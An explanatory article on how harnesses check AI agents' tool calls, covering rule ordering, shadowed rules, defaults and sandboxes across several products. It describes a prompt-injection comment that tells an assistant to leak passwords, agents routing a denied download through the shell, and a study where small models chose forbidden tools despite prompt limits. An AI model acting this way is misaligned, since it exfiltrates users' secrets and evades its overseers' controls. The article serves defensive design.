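# Permission rules and cached access decisions for AI agents that use tools

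## How a tool call is checked before it runs

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools to carry out a user's request. A tool is a piece of software that the model can call by name, for instance to read a file or send an email. The model only produces text, so another program has to carry out its actions, and that program can check each action first and refuse it. Permission rules determine whether the program runs the action, refuses it, or asks the user, and the outcome is called an access decision. Because an agent can make dozens of calls in one task, many systems cache access decisions, which means they store them for reuse. Caching saves time and means the user has to answer fewer questions, but it can also allow an action that a fresh check would have stopped.

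Access rules are much older than language models, but an agent's actions are harder to predict than those of conventional software. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that the code in conventional software fixes the sequence of calls, whereas an agent composes its sequence as it runs, from text that mixes the user's instructions with whatever else the agent has read.

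### The agent loop

Anthropic's developer documentation describes the loop in which an agent uses tools. The model receives the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. It replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, runs the tools and adds their results to the conversation, and the model replies again. This continues until a reply contains no tool call. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a harness that supplies file access, command execution and permission checks, and Claude is the model inside it.

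A developer keeps a project in the folder `/work/app`. One of its tests fails, and she asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent has four tools. `read_file` returns a file's contents, `write_file` replaces them, `run_shell` runs a command line on her computer, and `http_request` contacts an address on the internet. In an uneventful run, the model calls `run_shell` to see the failure, reads the test and the code it checks, writes a correction, reruns the test, and reports in plain text that it passes.

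Each of those calls is a small structured message. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists its parts: an identifier, the name of the tool, and an input that holds the arguments. The first call in the example might look like this:

```
{
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "run_shell",
  "input": { "command": "pytest tests/test_dates.py" }
}
```

A tool call is only a message until the harness reads it and runs the command. The harness then sends back a result with the same identifier, the command's output and, if something went wrong, an error flag. The check happens after the model writes the message and before the harness runs the command.

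### Whose authority the agent uses

When the developer starts the agent on her computer, its commands run under her account. Unless something confines them, they can do whatever she could do herself, such as read her private keys, delete an unrelated project, or push code to a shared repository. She started the agent for a much narrower purpose. Zhou and Zhang use three terms to describe this difference. *Authority* is all the resources that a person or program may reach and all the effects that it may cause. A *grant* gives the agent part of the user's authority for a task, under stated conditions. An *approval* is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a reviewer, that permits one sensitive operation or widens the grant.

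The developer has authority over her whole account, but she intends to grant the agent authority only for a test in `/work/app`. She has probably never written that grant down, and the operating system has no record of it, so some other component has to enforce it.

### From the proposal to the tool

Suppose the model concludes that the test fails because of an outdated library, and proposes an `http_request` to a host that the developer never mentioned. The enforcement component, which sits between the model and the tools, holds the call back. The decision component compares the call with the policy, which is the whole set of rules, and returns an answer.

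*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the exchange in a research system. The enforcement component, which goes by its traditional name, reference monitor, builds a description of the action from its type, its arguments and the context of the message, then passes it to the decision component, a policy engine. If the engine allows the action, the monitor releases the call to the tool. If the engine denies it, the monitor blocks the call and sends the caller an explanation.

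*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of agents that disclose private context through their tool calls, places the check after the model has generated the arguments and before the tool runs. Before that point the request's destination is not yet settled, and afterward the request has already left the computer. A check at this point can also block actions that a check on data access would allow. In the scheme of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it can stop an agent from placing an order or moving funds even when the agent was allowed to read the data behind that action.

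An access decision has three possible values. *Agentao* (2026), which presents another agent runtime, writes the decision as a function:

D : T × A × Σ × P → {allow, ask, deny}

Here T is the set of tools, A the possible arguments, Σ the current state of the run and P the active policy. (Agentao uses "prompt" for "ask".) On an allow, the call runs without anyone being asked, and on a deny, it does not run. On an ask, the harness holds the call and shows it to a person, who decides whether it runs. Asking suits legitimate actions that have consequences, but it only works while somebody is there to answer. For agents that run unattended, Anthropic offers a setting that makes the harness deny every call it would otherwise ask about.

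When a tool call is denied in Claude Code, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A user who answers no can add a comment, which Claude Code passes to the model as the reason. In the main conversation, a no without a comment stops the turn. Developers often want the model to try another approach, but a model that is denied its library download through `http_request` may attempt the same download through `run_shell`, so a policy that covers only `http_request` may not prevent the download.

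### Prompt injection

Permission checks also need to guard against prompt injection, which is text in a document, web page or tool result that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, a project file might contain a comment instructing any automated assistant to send the project's configuration, including passwords, to an outside address. The developer didn't write the comment and may never see it, but once `read_file` returns it, the model receives it in the same stream of text as her request and can't reliably tell the two apart. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent policies, is therefore designed to block forbidden calls even when an attacker can influence which operations the agent chooses, their arguments and their order, and even when the agent proposes those calls deliberately. Using only trusted tools doesn't prevent prompt injection, because a trustworthy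 retrieval tool can still return text that an attacker wrote.

### Three principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, pictures a wall around each protected object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. It gives eight principles for building such guards, meant more as warnings than as absolute rules. Three of them apply directly to agents.

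*Least privilege* is the principle that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Its main benefit is that accidents and errors do less damage. To fix a test in `/work/app`, the agent has to read and write in that folder and run the test command. It may well not need `http_request`, and removing that tool blocks the most direct way to leak data through the injected comment. The principle is difficult to apply because, as Zhou and Zhang observe, an agent can choose among plans that need different privileges, so what the job requires depends partly on which plan it chooses.

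Under *fail-safe defaults*, the policy lists what the agent may do, and the default is to refuse any call that matches no rule. Saltzer and Schroeder justify this by the consequences of a mistake in the list. If a developer lists the permitted commands but forgets the code formatter, she finds out within minutes because the agent's call is refused. If she instead lists the forbidden commands and forgets a dangerous one, nothing fails visibly, so she may never find out.

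*Complete mediation* requires a check of every access to every object. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" also advises designers to be sceptical of remembering the result of an earlier check. For agents, this is the hardest of the three principles to satisfy, because a single tool call can contain many accesses. When the agent runs a test, the test program opens files and may contact hosts, but a check on the call covers only one line of text. Anthropic's documentation acknowledges that a rule denying edits to a folder blocks Claude Code's own file tools and some recognisable shell commands, but that a script the agent runs can still open and change files there. It points to enforcement by the operating system as the remedy.

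### Why the check sits outside the model

Writing a restriction into the prompt, such as "work only in `/work/app`" or "do not use the network", does not replace these checks, because it influences the model but the model can still produce any tool call. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, instructions shape what the model attempts but do not change what the harness allows. *ConfGuard* (2026), which applies a deterministic policy outside the model to agents that plan industrial maintenance, calls this approach the dominant pattern of defence.

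The policy and the monitor that enforces it must be outside the agent's control. *Agenra* lets the agent request a call but forbids it to change the policy or issue approvals, and requires protection for the monitor itself. In the running example, if `write_file` could overwrite a policy file inside `/work/app`, the agent could change its own limits.

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured how often models break a restriction that exists only in the prompt. The test used 507 tool definitions modelled on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, each tagged with a domain such as payments, messaging or developer tools. Uppala wrote 200 tasks by hand, each giving an agent from one domain a request that encouraged it to use a tool from another. Fifty tasks named the forbidden operation, fifty only implied it, fifty claimed special rank or permission, and fifty led up to the forbidden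 step through a harmless one. The models tested were two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and a small commercial one, Claude Haiku 4.5.

Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it was given all the tools from both domains (between 71 and 182) and no guidance. In the second, it was given the same tools and a prompt that listed the authorised ones by name and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy, which is a program between the agent and the tools, removed the unauthorised tools from the list before the model received it. The figures are the share of tasks on which the model chose an unauthorised tool.

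| Model | No guidance | Told which tools were authorised | Proxy filtered the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because a model cannot pick a forbidden tool from a list that contains none. The middle column is more informative. An explicit list helped Llama a great deal but Qwen only a little. On tasks that only implied the forbidden operation, Qwen chose a forbidden tool slightly more often with the list (58%) than without it (52%), though with fifty tasks that difference could be chance. Claims of rank worked best on Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and still did so in 22% with the list.

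These results should be discounted somewhat because the test forced the model to call a tool every time, so it could not decline. In a second test, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that their authorised tools could not satisfy. With only the prompt to restrain them, Haiku called no tool on 99% of the requests, Qwen on 35% and Llama on 13%. The requests differed from those in the main test, but Haiku's 11.5% probably overstates how often it would call an unauthorised tool when free to decline. Results from three small models are also weak evidence of how larger ones behave. An outside check can still be justified despite these limits, because the case for it requires only that the rate is above zero and that the developer cannot know it beforehand.

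On 140 permitted requests, Llama succeeded more often with the proxy than with the prompt alone (82.1% against 77.9%), but Qwen succeeded less often (48.6% against 60.7%). Haiku succeeded on fewer than one in five either way. The proxy refused none of the authorised calls that the models attempted, and Uppala attributes the differences to the change in which tools the models could see. The proxy added a negligible delay, with a median of about 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine.

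The proxy uses attribute-based access control. A 2014 guide for US federal agencies by Hu, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues defines this as deciding on a request by comparing attributes of the requester, the object and the operation with a policy. The agent presents a signed token that states its role, and a policy file maps the role to permitted domains. The proxy applies the policy when the agent requests the list of tools and again when it calls one. The second check catches tool names that the model invented or picked up from injected text. The agents in the experiment reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, whose draft specification allows a server to return only the tools that the caller's credentials permit.

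Uppala lists what the proxy does not defend against. An attacker who steals the key that signs the tokens can claim any role, and an attacker who controls a tool server can plant malicious text in the tool descriptions. An agent can also hand work to a second agent with wider permissions. Another limit is that the proxy decides by the tool's domain and ignores the arguments. The developer in the example can remove `http_request` from the agent's view and lose little, but the agent needs `run_shell` to run the test, and that tool can also delete the project or contact an outside host. She therefore needs rules that distinguish one `run_shell` command from another.

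## Ordered rule lists and the default when no rule matches

The developer can write rules that give different `run_shell` commands different decisions. Each rule pairs a condition on a requested call with the decision to return when the condition holds, and the policy adds a default for calls that match no rule. A call often matches several rules with conflicting decisions. Products with similar-looking configuration files resolve these conflicts in different ways, so the same list can protect a file in one product and expose it in another.

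### A policy as a list of rules

In symbols, a policy with n rules is

P = ⟨(c₁, d₁), (c₂, d₂), …, (cₙ, dₙ); d₀⟩

Each condition cᵢ is a function that returns true or false for a call x. Each decision dᵢ is allow, ask or deny, and d₀ is the default. M(x) is the set of rules whose conditions hold for x. If M(x) is empty, the answer is d₀. If every rule in M(x) has the same decision, that decision is the answer. Order and priority matter only when the matching rules disagree.

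In *Agentao*, each rule's condition tests the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the run, and the rule matches when all three tests pass. The state test can, for example, limit a rule to read-only sessions.

Suppose the failing test is now in a part of the project written in JavaScript, so that the agent runs it with `npm test`. The developer writes this policy:

```
R1  allow  read_file     any file under /work/app
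R2  deny   read_file     any file named .env
R3  allow  run_shell     the command "npm test"
R4  ask    run_shell     any command
R5  allow  http_request  the package registry
    default: deny
```

Programmers commonly keep passwords and keys in a file named `.env`, and JavaScript projects download their libraries from the package registry. She wants the agent to leave the passwords alone, run the tests without asking her first, and contact no host except the registry.

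### Three ways to read the same list

The three procedures look like this in outline:

```
first_match(call):
    for each rule, from the top:
        if its condition holds: return its decision
    return the default

last_match(call):
    result = the default
    for each rule, from the top:
        if its condition holds: result = its decision
    return result

deny_overrides(call):
    collect the decisions of all rules whose conditions hold
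    if any is deny: return deny
    if any is ask: return ask
    if any is allow: return allow
    return the default
```

ToolRegistry, a Python library that manages an agent's tools, applies the first matching rule, according to its manual, *Permission System*. The agent framework Chimera applies the last matching rule, and its documentation, *Permissions*, compares this to `.gitignore` files, in which programmers list what version control should skip. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, applies the strictest decision among all matching rules, according to OpenAI's *Rules*.

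Deny-overrides only specifies that a matching deny wins. A designer still has to decide whether ask or allow takes precedence, and some products choose allow. The table shows both orderings.

| Call | Rules that match | First match | Last match | Deny, then ask, then allow | Deny, then allow, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read `/work/app/.env` | R1, R2 | allow | deny | deny | deny |
| Run `npm test` | R3, R4 | allow | ask | ask | allow |
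| Contact an unknown host | none | deny | deny | deny | deny |

First match lets the agent access the passwords because R1 covers every file in the folder and the search stops there. Last match protects the passwords but interrupts the developer at every test run because R4, which covers all commands, comes after R3. Only the right-hand column shows the results she wanted.

She can repair the list for either ordered procedure by moving rules. First match needs the narrow rule ahead of the broad one, so she has to move R2 above R1 but can leave R3 where it is. Last match needs the broad rule first, so she can leave R1 and R2 where they are but has to move R4 above R3. No single order works for both procedures, so a list copied from a first-match product into a last-match one will change its meaning, probably without an error message.

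Where ask ranks above allow, R4 overrides R3 whatever their order, so she has to delete R4 and rely on a default of ask instead. Zed's *Tool Permissions* describes a code editor that makes this easy, because each tool can have its own default that overrides the global one. She would set the terminal's default to "confirm", add an allow pattern for `npm test`, and set the global default to deny.

The procedures are closely related. Last match gives the same answers as first match on the reversed list, and deny-overrides gives the same answers as first match on a list that the software has sorted by decision. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, sorts rules by number instead. Each rule has a priority from 0 to 999, and the matching rule with the highest priority applies, according to Google's *Policy engine*. The procedures differ in whether whoever writes the rules has to get the order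 right or the software imposes one.

### Shadowed rules

A rule is shadowed when some other rule decides every call that it matches. Under first match, if Sᵢ is the set of calls for which cᵢ holds, rule i is shadowed when

Sᵢ ⊆ S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁

Under last match, the union is of the later rules instead, and in the developer's list R4 shadows R3 completely. Under first match, R2 is only partly shadowed, but deleting it would change no decision. Inside `/work/app`, R1 decides before the search reaches R2. Outside that folder, R2 decides, but it returns deny, as the default would. Anyone who reads the file will still reasonably believe that the line denying `.env` files works.

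A sample policy in ToolRegistry's documentation has a similar problem. ToolRegistry's rules can match tags that programmers attach to tools, and the sample puts the rule that allows read-only tools before the rule that denies privileged ones. If someone registers a tool with both tags, such as one that reads a password store, the policy would allow it because the first matching rule applies.

Overlapping rules are not necessarily a mistake. Under first match, R3 is a deliberate exception to R4. A checking program can find the overlap, but only the author knows which decision she intended.

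One way to find shadowed rules is to compare their conditions. For fixed commands, tool names and folder prefixes, a program can test whether one condition falls inside another. The developer's five rules make ten pairs, and only two overlap and disagree, R1 with R2 and R3 with R4. These two pairs account for both calls whose decisions changed between procedures. Checking pairs can miss a rule that several others cover together but not individually. It is also unreliable when conditions are arbitrary code, as ToolRegistry permits, because no program can decide for every pair of functions whether one covers the other.

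A second method, which works with any kind of condition, is to delete one rule at a time and re-evaluate a collection of sample calls. If no decision changes, the rule is shadowed, it duplicates the default or another rule, or the collection lacks a call that would show its effect. This test would have flagged R2.

Some products include tools for testing rules. In Codex, a rule can include examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, which Codex checks when it loads the file. These examples test only the rule's own condition, so they would still pass if another rule overruled it. A separate Codex command is more useful for finding overruled rules because it prints the strictest decision for a given command line and all the rules that matched. Zed has a similar checker on its settings pages. Logs can also help. The evaluation function in ToolRegistry's *Permissions* returns the matching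 rule, so a harness can record which rule decided each call. A rule that hasn't appeared in the log for months is worth reviewing, though it may guard against something rare.

### Why deny-overrides cannot make an exception

Deny-overrides ignores order because it takes the strictest decision in the set M(x). When ask ranks as stricter than allow, adding a rule can tighten the decision for a call that some rule already matches, or leave it unchanged, but never loosen it. A new allow rule can loosen the decision only for calls that matched no existing rule and so received the default. An administrator can therefore add a deny rule without reading the rest of the file, and nobody can cancel it by adding an allow rule.

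If a deny always overrides an allow, nobody can write an exception to a deny. *Permissions*, the documentation for Docker's agent runner, gives an example. A user's global settings deny every command that starts with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, and one agent's configuration allows `sudo apt update`. The deny overrides the allow, so the agent can't run the update even if it is harmless.

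The same difficulty arises with `.env` files. Many projects include a `.env.example` file, which lists the settings a programmer has to fill in and contains no real passwords. OpenCode's *Permissions* describes a coding agent that uses last match. Its built-in policy first allows everything, then asks before reads of `*.env` and `*.env.*`, and then allows `*.env.example`. Under strictest-wins, the final allow rule would have no effect, so the ask rule would have to exclude the example file in its own condition. If the pattern language has no way to say "except", the author must replace one broad rule with several narrow ones, which won't cover any case she forgets.

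A rule that denies every call acts as the default when it comes last in a first-match list. Under deny-overrides, where any matching deny wins, the same rule blocks every call, so refusing unmatched calls has to be the default itself rather than a rule.

Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for a rule engine, requires implementations to offer four ways of resolving conflicts between policies: deny-overrides, allow-overrides, "most specific wins" and highest priority, which is the default method. Under allow-overrides, any matching allow wins. Under "most specific wins", a rule for one agent beats a rule for the whole organisation. Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine* illustrates allow-overrides with a global rule that denies everything, at priority 100, and an exception for a research agent, which wins despite its lower priority of 50. The tutorial recommends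 allow-overrides for deployments that deny everything and then grant exceptions, and deny-overrides for those that allow by default but have firm prohibitions. Every method except deny-overrides lets an allow defeat a deny in some cases, so those methods depend on careful rule-writing. Under allow-overrides, for example, a single allow rule that is carelessly broad defeats every deny in the policy.

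### Evaluation orders in current products

Claude Code sorts its rules by decision but puts other controls between them. Anthropic describes six steps for applications built on its agent software:

1. Hooks, which are small programs that the developer supplies, inspect the call and may deny it.
2. A matching deny rule blocks the call.
3. A matching ask rule sends the call to a callback, which is a function in the developer's application that can put the question to a person.
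4. The permission mode, a setting for the whole session, may approve the call. One mode approves file edits in the project folder, and another approves nearly everything.
5. A matching allow rule approves the call. So does Claude Code itself for certain harmless calls, such as reading a file in the project folder.
6. Anything still undecided goes to the callback.

With the developer's rules, the read of `/work/app/.env` stops at step 2. R4 sends `npm test` to the callback at step 3, before the allow in R3 is checked. If she deletes R4, `npm test` passes at step 5 and other commands that need approval reach the callback at step 6, which is what she wanted R4 to do. The request to the unknown host also reaches step 6, so she is asked about it, whereas her own list would have returned deny.

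The mode comes after deny and ask rules, so those rules still apply in the mode that approves nearly everything. The callback comes after the mode, so a developer who writes her safety checks in the callback and then chooses a permissive mode has largely disabled them. A broad allow rule for a tool has the same effect on that tool. Both are cases of shadowing in which the shadowed check is a function instead of a rule. Anthropic's TypeScript software prints a warning in some of these cases, but the warning doesn't account for allow rules from settings files.

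Azure SRE Agent, which does operations work on Microsoft's cloud, checks deny rules, then allow rules, then ask rules, according to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*. It would therefore run `npm test` without asking. Microsoft ranks allow above ask so that a user can stop the agent from asking about a tool she has already checked. But any user can add an allow rule for a single conversation and so waive a confirmation that an administrator wanted. An administrator can prevent this by writing a hook that requires confirmation, because hooks come before all the rules.

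In Claude Code, deny and ask rules still apply when a hook returns allow, but in Azure SRE Agent, an allow from a hook overrides even a global deny. Microsoft limits the risk by letting only administrators create hooks and by logging each override. Still, an administrator has to read the hooks as well as the list of global denies to know which calls are always blocked.

Docker's agent runner checks rules in the same order as Azure SRE Agent (deny, allow, ask), then applies a "safety mode" to calls that no rule settled. The runner labels each call safe, destructive or unknown, and the mode assigns a decision to each label. In "balanced" mode, the runner allows safe calls and prompts for the others. In "restricted" mode, it allows safe calls and denies the others. The default d₀ therefore depends on the call rather than being fixed. In "restricted" mode, Docker's order gives the developer all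 three outcomes she intended, provided nobody has marked the `http_request` tool as read-only. If someone had, the runner would label the call safe and contact the unknown host.

### Rules from users, projects and organisations

Usually more than one person writes the rules. A company has a security policy, a project's maintainers store rules among its files, and each developer has her own preferences. A project's rules need particular care because they are included with the code, which may come from a stranger. Codex therefore loads them only after the user marks the project as trusted.

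Anthropic's *Configure permissions* lists five levels of settings for Claude Code, from highest to lowest priority: settings managed by an organisation, command-line arguments, a developer's private settings for the project, the project's shared settings, and the user's general settings. The ranking doesn't affect deny rules, because Claude Code checks deny rules from every level before any allow rule. A deny rule in either the user's or the project's settings therefore blocks an action that the other allows.

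Gemini CLI also ranks its levels, but there the ranking applies to every decision. The engine computes

final priority = level + (rule's own priority ÷ 1000)

where the user's level is 4 and the administrator's is 5. A rule's own priority is at most 999, so the fraction always stays below one. The strongest user rule reaches 4.999 and the weakest administrator rule 5.000. This stops a user from lifting an administrator's deny, but it equally stops a cautious user from denying something that the administrator has allowed. Claude Code lets her tighten the policy for herself. Google also warns that the level for project rules currently has no effect, so a deny that a team stores with its project in the designated folder protects nothing.

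In OpenCode, the last matching rule decides. The program loads lower-priority files first, then appends the global rules and then the rules for the particular agent, so an agent's own rule can cancel a global deny. This suits a developer who wants to give one agent more freedom, but an organisation that wants a firm prohibition can't rely on these rules. OpenCode therefore also has separate policies, which apply after the rules have produced a decision. They can turn an allow or an ask into a deny but can never grant anything, and an organisation's policies override the project's.

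In Azure SRE Agent, only the global level can hold deny and ask rules, and the levels for one agent or one conversation can only add allows. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes the opposite approach, still in beta, in which a project's rule replaces its group's rule but must be at least as strict. Azure SRE Agent's approach suits an on-call engineer who needs a temporary permission at night, while GitLab's suits a company that expects some projects to hold more sensitive data than others and doesn't want project maintainers to relax its rules.

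Microsoft's draft specification for Agent OS shows that a higher-level deny is hard to enforce when lower-level policy files can set their own priorities. A policy file in a subfolder can replace a parent folder's rule by reusing its name, unless that rule is a deny. Microsoft's *ADR 0014* (2026), which records that decision, cites in support the deny-overrides method of XACML, an established standard for access policies. But this only protects a deny from being replaced by a rule with the same name. After merging the files, the engine sorts all the rules by priority and applies the first match, so an allow with a different name and a higher priority number still comes before the parent's deny. A subfolder's file can also declare that it inherits nothing, which removes all the parent's rules, including its denies. An organisation that needs its denies to hold should therefore control who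 can write these files, and in particular make sure that the agent can't.

### Allow, ask or deny by default

The default applies to every call that the author of the rules didn't foresee, which for the developer includes a request to the unknown host. If the default is allow, the request leaves her computer and she may never know about it. If it is ask, she sees the host's name and has to judge whether the agent needs it. If it is deny, the agent gets a refusal and has to work without access to the host.

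TanStack, which publishes open-source libraries for web developers, recommends allow for trusted development work and deny for untrusted or production runs. It uses ask when the programmer specifies nothing, and notes that asking spares her from listing every safe command. But asking relies on her answering carefully each time. Deny takes more work at the start. Her list has no rule for `write_file`, so the agent can find the fault and run the tests but can't save a correction. She will discover the omission the first time the agent tries to save one, which is the advantage Saltzer and Schroeder claimed for refusing by default.

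Missing information is another reason to make deny the default. In Microsoft's draft specification, a condition counts as false if it refers to a detail missing from the call. If the condition belongs to a deny rule, the rule doesn't match, and under a default of allow the forbidden call may go through. If it belongs to an allow rule under a default of deny, the engine refuses a legitimate call and somebody will report the error. The draft still makes allow the default, as does the library described in ai-tool-guard's *Policy Engine* documentation, even though that library applies the strictest rule when several match.

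The stated default doesn't always apply. OpenCode returns "ask" when no rule matches, but its built-in policy begins with a rule that allows everything, so some rule always matches. Unlisted actions therefore run without asking the user, including reading and editing files outside the project. ToolRegistry returns "deny" when a policy exists and no rule matches, but it allows every call when nobody has set a policy. A program that fails to load its policy file and keeps running would therefore have no restrictions.

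#### When nobody is there to answer

Most of these products turn an "ask" into a "deny" when an agent runs overnight or on a server, some automatically and some only in a particular mode, but Azure SRE Agent does the opposite.

| Product | No rule matches | An ask rule matches and nobody is there |
|---|---|---|
| ToolRegistry | deny, or allow if no policy exists | deny, unless the programmer chose another fallback |
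| Claude Code (Anthropic) | callback | deny in "don't ask" mode |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | built-in rules: mostly allow for reads, ask for writes | deny |
| Azure SRE Agent (Microsoft) | runs, unless the tool itself requires approval | runs in Autonomous mode |
| Docker's agent runner | depends on the safety mode | in "restricted" mode, safe calls run and others get a deny |
| OpenCode | ask, but a built-in rule allows everything | depends on the program that runs the agent |

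The developer's list behaves differently once she goes home. Under last match, `npm test` returns ask, which she can approve with a keystroke during the day. After she leaves, the ask becomes a deny, which stops the task because the agent can't run the one test it has to fix. In Azure SRE Agent's Autonomous mode, by contrast, every command that R4 would have held for her approval runs without it.

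Converting an ask rule to a deny assumes that the call requires a person's consent, while converting it to an allow assumes that the question only gives the person a chance to object, which no longer applies when nobody is watching. Whoever wrote the rule may have meant either, so anyone who moves a policy to unattended use should review its ask rules one by one and replace each with an allow or a deny, using a deny for anything that must never happen without a person.

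#### Missing rules and failed checks

GitLab's initial rules allow tools that read and require approval for tools that write or delete. A tool with no rule at any level defaults to "Always Allow", but if the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools at all.

A service failure and a missing rule could reasonably be treated differently. When the service fails, a strict rule may exist that the software can't see, whereas when a working service finds no rule, it is at least clear that nobody wrote one. But an administrator may have written no rule because she considered the tool harmless, or because the tool appeared yesterday and she hasn't looked at it. Defaulting to "Always Allow" means assuming that she has considered the tool, which is risky because new tools arrive often in agent systems.

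Microsoft's draft is less consistent about how to handle errors. One clause requires the engine to deny the call after any error, including a failure to contact an outside policy service. Under another, the engine skips a service that returns an error, tries the next, and uses the default if all of them fail. The draft's default is to allow, so under the second clause an outage would permit calls that the policy service would have denied. An implementer can remove the conflict by setting the default to deny.

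#### Allow lists under a default of allow

An allow list names the permitted tools, but it excludes other tools only if the default does. When the default is allow, an unlisted call gets the same decision as a listed one, so deleting the list would change nothing, except where an entry was overriding an ask or a deny.

Anthropic warns that Claude Code will still approve calls to run commands and edit files if a developer lists only the file-reading tool under `allowed_tools` but chooses the mode that bypasses permission checks. The list specifies which tools to approve without asking, and that mode already approves almost everything. For an agent with tight limits, Anthropic recommends combining the list with the "don't ask" mode, which denies any call that would otherwise prompt for approval. Even then, calls that never need approval still run, including reads in the project folder and a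 set of read-only commands. To remove a built-in tool entirely, the developer must list it under `disallowed_tools`.

In Microsoft's draft, one kind of policy has an `allowed_tools` field, and an empty list there permits every tool. An administrator who removes tools from the list one at a time restricts the agent further with each deletion, until deleting the last entry permits every tool.

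## What a rule can look at in a tool call

The developer's five rules test the name of a tool, the path of a file, a web host or the text of a command. Other products also test tags, attributes of the user and the resource, and the record of earlier calls. The table lists the conditions roughly from coarsest to finest.

| Condition | Can separate | Cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `read_file` from `run_shell` | `npm test` from a command that deletes the project |
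| Tool tag | read-only tools from tools that write | two calls to the same tool |
| Argument value | a web request that fetches from one that submits | two requests with the same value and different purposes |
| File path | `/work/app/src` from `/work/app/.env` | a file of notes from a copy of the passwords under an innocent name |
| Web host | the package registry from an unknown host | a download from the registry and an upload to it |
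| Command text | `npm test` from `npm install` | `npm test` before and after somebody edits the tests |
| Attributes of user and resource | a public file from one labelled secret | the developer's own request from an injected one made in her name |
| Earlier calls | a web request made before reading a secret from one made after | the same sequence of calls made for two different reasons |

### Names, tags and arguments

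The harness always knows which tool the model called, so a condition on the name is reliable, but the name of a general tool such as `run_shell` gives little information about what the call will do. Wildcards in names add a risk because an outside server chooses the names of its own tools. In an allow rule, Claude Code therefore accepts a wildcard only after the exact name of a server that the user has configured, and Anthropic says it ignores a bare `*`. A rule can also use the wrong tool name without causing a warning. Claude Code uses the name `Edit` in path rules for all its writing tools, so a deny rule for `Write` on a folder matches no call.

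A tag lets one rule cover tools that the developer hasn't installed yet. Under the Model Context Protocol, however, each server marks its own tools read-only, so the rule relies on the server's author to label them honestly. "Read-only" also describes only whether a tool changes anything. A read-only tool can still leak a password by including it in the URL it requests.

Conditions on arguments work best when the argument settles the effect, as the recipient of a payment does.

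### Paths and hosts

The files a path condition covers depend on where its pattern starts. In Claude Code, a deny rule for reading `.env` covers files of that name in the current folder and below it, but not those in a parent folder or another project. A path can also be a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. Claude Code checks both the link and its target, applying an allow rule only if both match and a deny rule if either does. A rule that allows access to `/work/app` therefore doesn't cover a link inside it that points to the developer's private key. A link's target can still change between the check and the use. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system that identifies the target before deciding and confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same object.

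A host condition limits where data can go, but an attacker may have an account on a permitted host. The condition also applies only to the tool it belongs to. A rule that limits Claude Code's web tool to one domain does not stop a shell command from reaching other domains, so Anthropic advises denying the shell's network commands and sending web traffic through the web tool.

### The text of a command and its effect

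`run_shell` has a single argument, a line of text, and a rule usually compares that line with a pattern. Some patterns match more commands than they seem to. In Claude Code, `git * main` matches both a command that merges a branch on the developer's computer and one that publishes her work to a shared server. Patterns can also match fewer commands than they seem to. Anthropic warns that shell patterns meant to constrain a command's arguments are "fragile", because the same download can be written in many ways that the pattern misses. The developer has to answer an extra question when an allow rule misses a command, but the command may run if a deny rule misses it.

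Compound commands, which join several shell commands on one line, are common. A rule that allowed any line beginning with `npm test` would also allow any command joined after it. Claude Code therefore splits the line at the separators it recognises and requires the rules to allow every part.

A wrapper is a program that runs another program, such as `timeout`, which stops a command that takes too long. Claude Code strips a fixed list of wrappers before matching, so the rule for `npm test` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`. The list leaves out programs that run a command inside a prepared development environment. An allow rule that matches everything starting with such a program approves any command run through it, including one that deletes files, so Anthropic recommends naming both the program and the inner command in the rule. Ordinary commands can act as wrappers too. For example, `find`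 searches for files, but some of its options delete the files it finds or run another program on them. A general allow rule for `find` does not cover those options.

Each of these repairs lets the checker account for a little more of how the shell works, but none of them helps with a script. `npm test` runs whatever the project's files define as its tests. The agent needs `write_file` to save its correction, and once the developer adds a rule that allows it, the agent can change those files and then run them under R3 without changing the text of the command. For the same reason, Claude Code's path rules don't stop a script that opens files itself.

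Zhou and Zhang put the requirement as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy the user approved, M(P) is the set of rules and credentials that implement it, and E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. Suppose the developer approves the policy "write only in `/work/app`" and implements it with a path rule and R3. These controls let a test script write elsewhere, which the policy does not permit, so the condition fails even though every rule worked as written.

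### Checks by the operating system

To open a file, start another program or contact a host, a program must make a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each such request is a system call. A check on system calls applies whichever program makes them, so it covers a script as well as the shell command that started it.

A sandbox fixes in advance which files and hosts a program may reach. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and every program they start. It adds the user's deny rules for reading and editing to its own limits, so the developer's rule about `.env` also applies inside `npm test`. The other tools run outside the sandbox and still depend on the permission rules.

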